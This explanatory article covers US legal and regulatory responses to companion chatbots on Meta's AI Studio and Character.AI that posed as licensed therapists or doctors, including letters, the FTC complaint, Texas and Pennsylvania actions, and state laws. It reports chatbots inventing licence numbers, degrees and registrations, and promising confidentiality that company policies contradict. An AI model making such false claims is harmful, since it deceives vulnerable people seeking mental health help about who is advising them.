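Four Democratic senators, Cory Booker, Alex Padilla, Adam Schiff and Peter Welch, wrote to Meta on 6 June 2025. According to 404 Media, they addressed the letter to two Meta executives, Joel Kaplan and Neil Potts, and to Daniel Eriksson of the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its content decisions. They urged Meta to "immediately investigate and limit the blatant deception" in the chatbots' replies. They also cited the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on sexual conversations with children and accused the industry of putting engagement ahead of users' well-being.

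The senators' letter had no legal force, so Meta did not have to answer it. It probably didn't cause the chatbots to change, since Cole found some of them already refusing to give licence numbers on the letter's date.

### The consumer groups' complaint

Four days later the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other organisations, including privacy groups and a healthcare workers' union, asked for an investigation of Meta and Character.AI. They wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states and Washington DC. They sent a copy to the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards, where Instagram's psychologist chatbot had told Cole she could verify its licence number, LP94372.

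The recipients enforce different laws. The FTC and the attorneys general can act against deceptive trade practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent, so it need not show that a chatbot can lie. Licensing boards deal with unlicensed practice, which can include merely claiming to hold a licence.

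The federation's main charge was that the chatbots falsely told users they were talking to a licensed provider. The characters kept up this claim when users questioned it, which weakens the best reply to the charge, that no reasonable person would believe a character is licensed when the same app offers mafia bosses and rude mothers. But the federation went too far in suggesting that the companies had put no controls on the practice, because Meta had introduced some before the federation filed its complaint.

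The charge about confidentiality is probably stronger, because both companies' policies contradicted what the characters promised. Meta could reply that its policies disclose how it uses chats, and that the federation showed only what the policies allow, not that anyone had used a therapy chat to sell advertising. But a privacy policy on another page is a poor defence against a direct promise in the chat. Calling the therapist fictional does not help much either, because a real company stores the user's real messages about their depression.

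The federation's argument based on the companies' terms is weaker. Meta's terms forbid people to use its AIs to "solicit professional advice", including medical advice, or to deceive others. Character.AI has a similar rule against content that seeks to provide such advice. The federation argued that it was deceptive to promote therapist characters while forbidding the advice they were meant to give. But these terms restrict what users may do and don't promise them anything. Read literally, Meta's rule on professional advice forbids a depressed person from asking a therapist chatbot for help.

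The federation argued more persuasively that the companies could bar such characters or make them answer truthfully about licences and confidentiality. It said Character.AI already blocked some characters, including Superman and Adolf Hitler, though its source was a Reddit thread.

The federation's last charge was that the warnings were inadequate. The companies can reply that they did warn people, but this defence is stronger for Character.AI, whose warning mentioned licences, than for Meta. The federation thought that better warnings would not fix all the problems.

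### Who supplied the words

Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, could defeat many of these claims. Under it, a service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information supplied by another "information content provider", defined as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A service that helped create the content can therefore lose protection. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

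The federation argued that no other human wrote the false claims. A creator can write a greeting or a few set replies but has no direct control over the rest of what the chatbot says. The federation's own chatbot on Character.AI, "Trauma therapist", had contradicted its description.

The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Why is Texas investigating Meta's AI Studio for offering unlicensed therapy?* took the opposite view. It argued that users made the therapist chatbots, that Meta only provided a creative tool, and that holding Meta liable for misuse of that tool might conflict with Section 230. A more developed version of this argument would be that the model only elaborates on the description the creator typed and the question the user asked.

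The answer may depend on which words are at issue:

| Words | Likely source | Case for Section 230 protection |
|---|---|---|
| A tagline or greeting that a creator wrote, claiming a licence | The creator | Strong |
| "Extensive experience", in a description that Meta's tool filled in | Meta's software, prompted by the creator | Weaker |
| The licence number LP94372 | Meta's model, as far as anyone knows | Weak |
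| The licence number 5255, from a character described as unlicensed | Character.AI's model, against the creator's description | Weakest |

These are predictions of how courts would rule. If the description of Cole's psychologist chatbot already called it licensed, Meta could argue that the creator supplied the unlawful part and the model only added detail. The licence number would still be Meta's contribution, and it is the detail most likely to persuade someone.

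The federation also cited a May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, as affirming that First Amendment rights do not attach to a chatbot's output. The judge wrote only that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so a company could still argue that the Constitution protects a fictional therapist's lines.

### The Texas investigation

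On 18 August 2025 Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, announced an investigation of chatbot platforms including AI Studio and Character.AI. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (Texas Attorney General, 2025) alleges that chatbots impersonated licensed professionals, fabricated qualifications, and promised confidentiality while the companies logged conversations and used them for targeted advertising.

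These allegations closely resemble the federation's, which Texas had received in June. Paxton's office described no tests of its own and gave no example of a misled child, although the title emphasized children.

Paxton sent the companies civil investigative demands, which are formal orders to provide documents or other information. An attorney general can issue one before deciding whether to sue, and a company that objects can ask a court to narrow it or set it aside. Receiving one does not mean that a company has broken the law, and the public usually does not see what the company hands over.

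The announcement cited Texas consumer protection laws against fraudulent claims, misrepresentations about privacy and the concealment of how companies use data, but did not name a statute for the new investigation. The state's main consumer protection statute is the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which forbids, among other things, claiming an approval or status that a person or service does not have. Falsely claiming a licence seems to fit that description well. The Texas Attorney General's office had also opened investigations under children's privacy laws, according to an earlier release.

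Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels replied, "We clearly label AIs," according to TechCrunch's *Texas attorney general accuses Meta, Character.AI of misleading kids*. Texas Scorecard also quoted the company as saying, "These AIs aren't licensed professionals." That is true, but some of the AIs had told users that they were. Labels may answer the charge that Meta concealed that the chatbots were software, but they do less to answer the charge that the chatbots invented qualifications.

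The Reason Foundation criticised Paxton for targeting Meta instead of the people who made the characters. It pointed out that Meta had marketed AI Studio for jokes, memes and travel advice. This is a fair objection to Paxton's suggestion that the platforms were "misleadingly marketing themselves as mental health tools". Texas would probably find it easier to prove what the characters claimed than to prove that Meta sold AI Studio as therapy.

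The foundation also argued that Meta could not police therapeutic talk. It quoted Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI prompt engineer, who doubted that anyone could define therapy without including a conversation with "your priest, bartender or best friend". That problem makes AI therapy hard to ban, but it matters much less for false claims to hold a licence. A company can stop a chatbot from calling itself a licensed psychologist without defining therapy, and Meta's scripted denials suggest that it could do this at least some of the time.

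One piece of the foundation's evidence may concern the wrong company. The foundation attributed to Meta a warning, found by *The Times*, that a psychologist character "is not a real person or licensed professional". But the federation had recorded almost exactly those words on Character.AI, and Meta's warning was different.

No lawsuit, settlement or finding from the Texas investigation of AI Studio was publicly known by early December 2026. Texas's 2026 suit against Meta over WhatsApp is separate, as is the suit that Paxton, then running for the US Senate, filed against OpenAI on 23 October. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that he accused the company of harms ranging from suicides to assisting mass shooters.

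### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, on 1 May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence. Meta is not a defendant. The evidence is a single conversation that a state investigator described in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

The investigator, William King, opened a free account from Harrisburg and searched for "psychiatry". He chose "Emilie", a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April it had recorded about 45,500 interactions. King wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help him, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within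 my remit as a Doctor."

The chatbot then claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration in the United Kingdom. When King asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and had done "a stint in Philadelphia", and it gave its licence number as PS306189. The state says this is not a valid number for practising medicine.

The petition contains one legal claim, under the state's Medical Practice Act. The act forbids unlicensed people to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth as authorized" to do so. The state can therefore rely on the character's false claim to be licensed, without having to show that it made a diagnosis or gave bad advice.

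Pennsylvania also does not have to show that the claim hurt anyone, because the act allows the medical board to seek a court order without proof that "any person is individually injured". The state could therefore win without finding a user who believed the character. It is asking for an order to stop the practice, not for money. Governor Shapiro's administration said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would restrict the company while the case continued.

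According to the law firm Dechert (2026), Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. It argues, among other things, that users who know they are reading fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. This argument would be a good defence to a user's fraud claim, but it fits Pennsylvania's case less well because the state does not claim that anyone relied on Emilie.

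A better version of the defence would be that a fictional doctor does not "hold forth" at all. An actor who plays a surgeon is not practising medicine, and the words "You are her patient" look like the setting for a scene. But an actor does not answer an audience member's questions about their own depression and then claim to be licensed in that person's state. A court would have to decide whether the disclaimer is enough to make such an exchange fiction.

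The court would also have to decide whether the law applies to software. The Associated Press' *Pa. sues AI company over medical chatbots* (2026) raised the question of whether an AI can practise medicine or only repeat material from the internet. Pennsylvania partly avoids this problem by suing the company, which, unlike Emilie, can be a legal person. But it accuses the company of "allowing" a character to pose as a doctor, which sounds like hosting someone else's content. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expected a Section 230 defence. He also thought a victory for Pennsylvania would encourage other states to use old licensing laws against chatbots.

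Such a victory could matter to services beyond Character.AI, since White reported that chatbots on five others gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. It would not automatically cover most of Instagram's therapist chatbots, though, because the Medical Practice Act covers psychiatrists as physicians, while psychologists, social workers and counsellors come under other laws and boards.

No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Kentucky sued the same company, Character.AI, in January on a different legal theory. The state alleges that the company preyed on children and led them to harm themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

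### State laws

Legislatures have responded mainly by restricting AI therapy itself or by forbidding AI to pose as a licensed professional. A chatbot that truthfully says, "I'm an AI and I have no licence, but let's work on your depression," would comply with a ban on false claims to be licensed but could still violate a restriction on AI therapy.

| State | Main restriction | In force |
|---|---|---|
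| Nevada | AI therapy | 2025 |
| Illinois | AI therapy without a licensed professional | 2025 |
| Vermont | AI independently delivering mental health services | 17 June 2026 |
| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots | 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Therapy not conducted by a licensed professional | 1 January 2027 |
| California | AI implying that it has a health care licence | 1 January 2026 |
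| Tennessee | AI represented as a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 |

The dates for the 2026 laws come from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee, but Tennessee's law is about how developers and operators present an AI. The categories also overlap, since Newsday describes the Illinois and Nevada laws as banning products that claim to provide mental health treatment, with fines of up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada.

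The bans on AI therapy have exceptions. Illinois still lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. Vermont allows services that are part of an approved research study (Digital Health Insights, 2026), which could leave room for trials like Therabot's. Utah chose not to ban therapy chatbots. Quartz (2026) reports that they may operate there if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them.

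The makers of Earkick, a chatbot that looks like a cartoon panda, at first avoided calling it a therapist. After users used the word in reviews, the makers adopted it so that the app would appear in searches, but they later dropped it. One of them told Newsday that much about the Illinois law was still "very muddy".

California's law most closely fits what happened on Instagram. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) applies the state's existing bans on falsely using professional titles to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI that uses those titles in its advertising or "functionality". The law also forbids terms implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and licensing boards can seek injunctions.

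A character that told a Californian today that it was a "licensed psychologist" would appear to break these rules, and Meta both develops the model and runs the service. But Cole's conversations took place months before the law took effect.

The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* treats it as unlicensed practice for an AI to pose as a licensee. It is less clear about who must comply, referring first to "any person, business, or organization" and later to people and entities that the board regulates, which would not ordinarily include Meta. The statute has no such limit. The board lists cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline as possible penalties, but threatening someone's psychology licence would have little effect on a technology company.

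In May 2026, New York's state senate passed a bill that would prevent the operator of a chatbot from escaping liability by telling users that the chatbot was not human. Dechert reported in June that the bill, which carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day, was awaiting action in the state assembly. Such a law would weaken the defence that Character Technologies is using in Pennsylvania. But no state law can override Section 230, which takes precedence over state laws that are inconsistent with it.

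### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, Instagram and Character Technologies, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It used its power to study an industry, which does not require it to suspect any company of breaking the law. The orders covered how the companies develop and approve characters, what they disclose to users and how they handle personal information. Those subjects are relevant to false licences, but the FTC's stated concern was the effect on children and teenagers, while most published tests of therapist characters involved adults.
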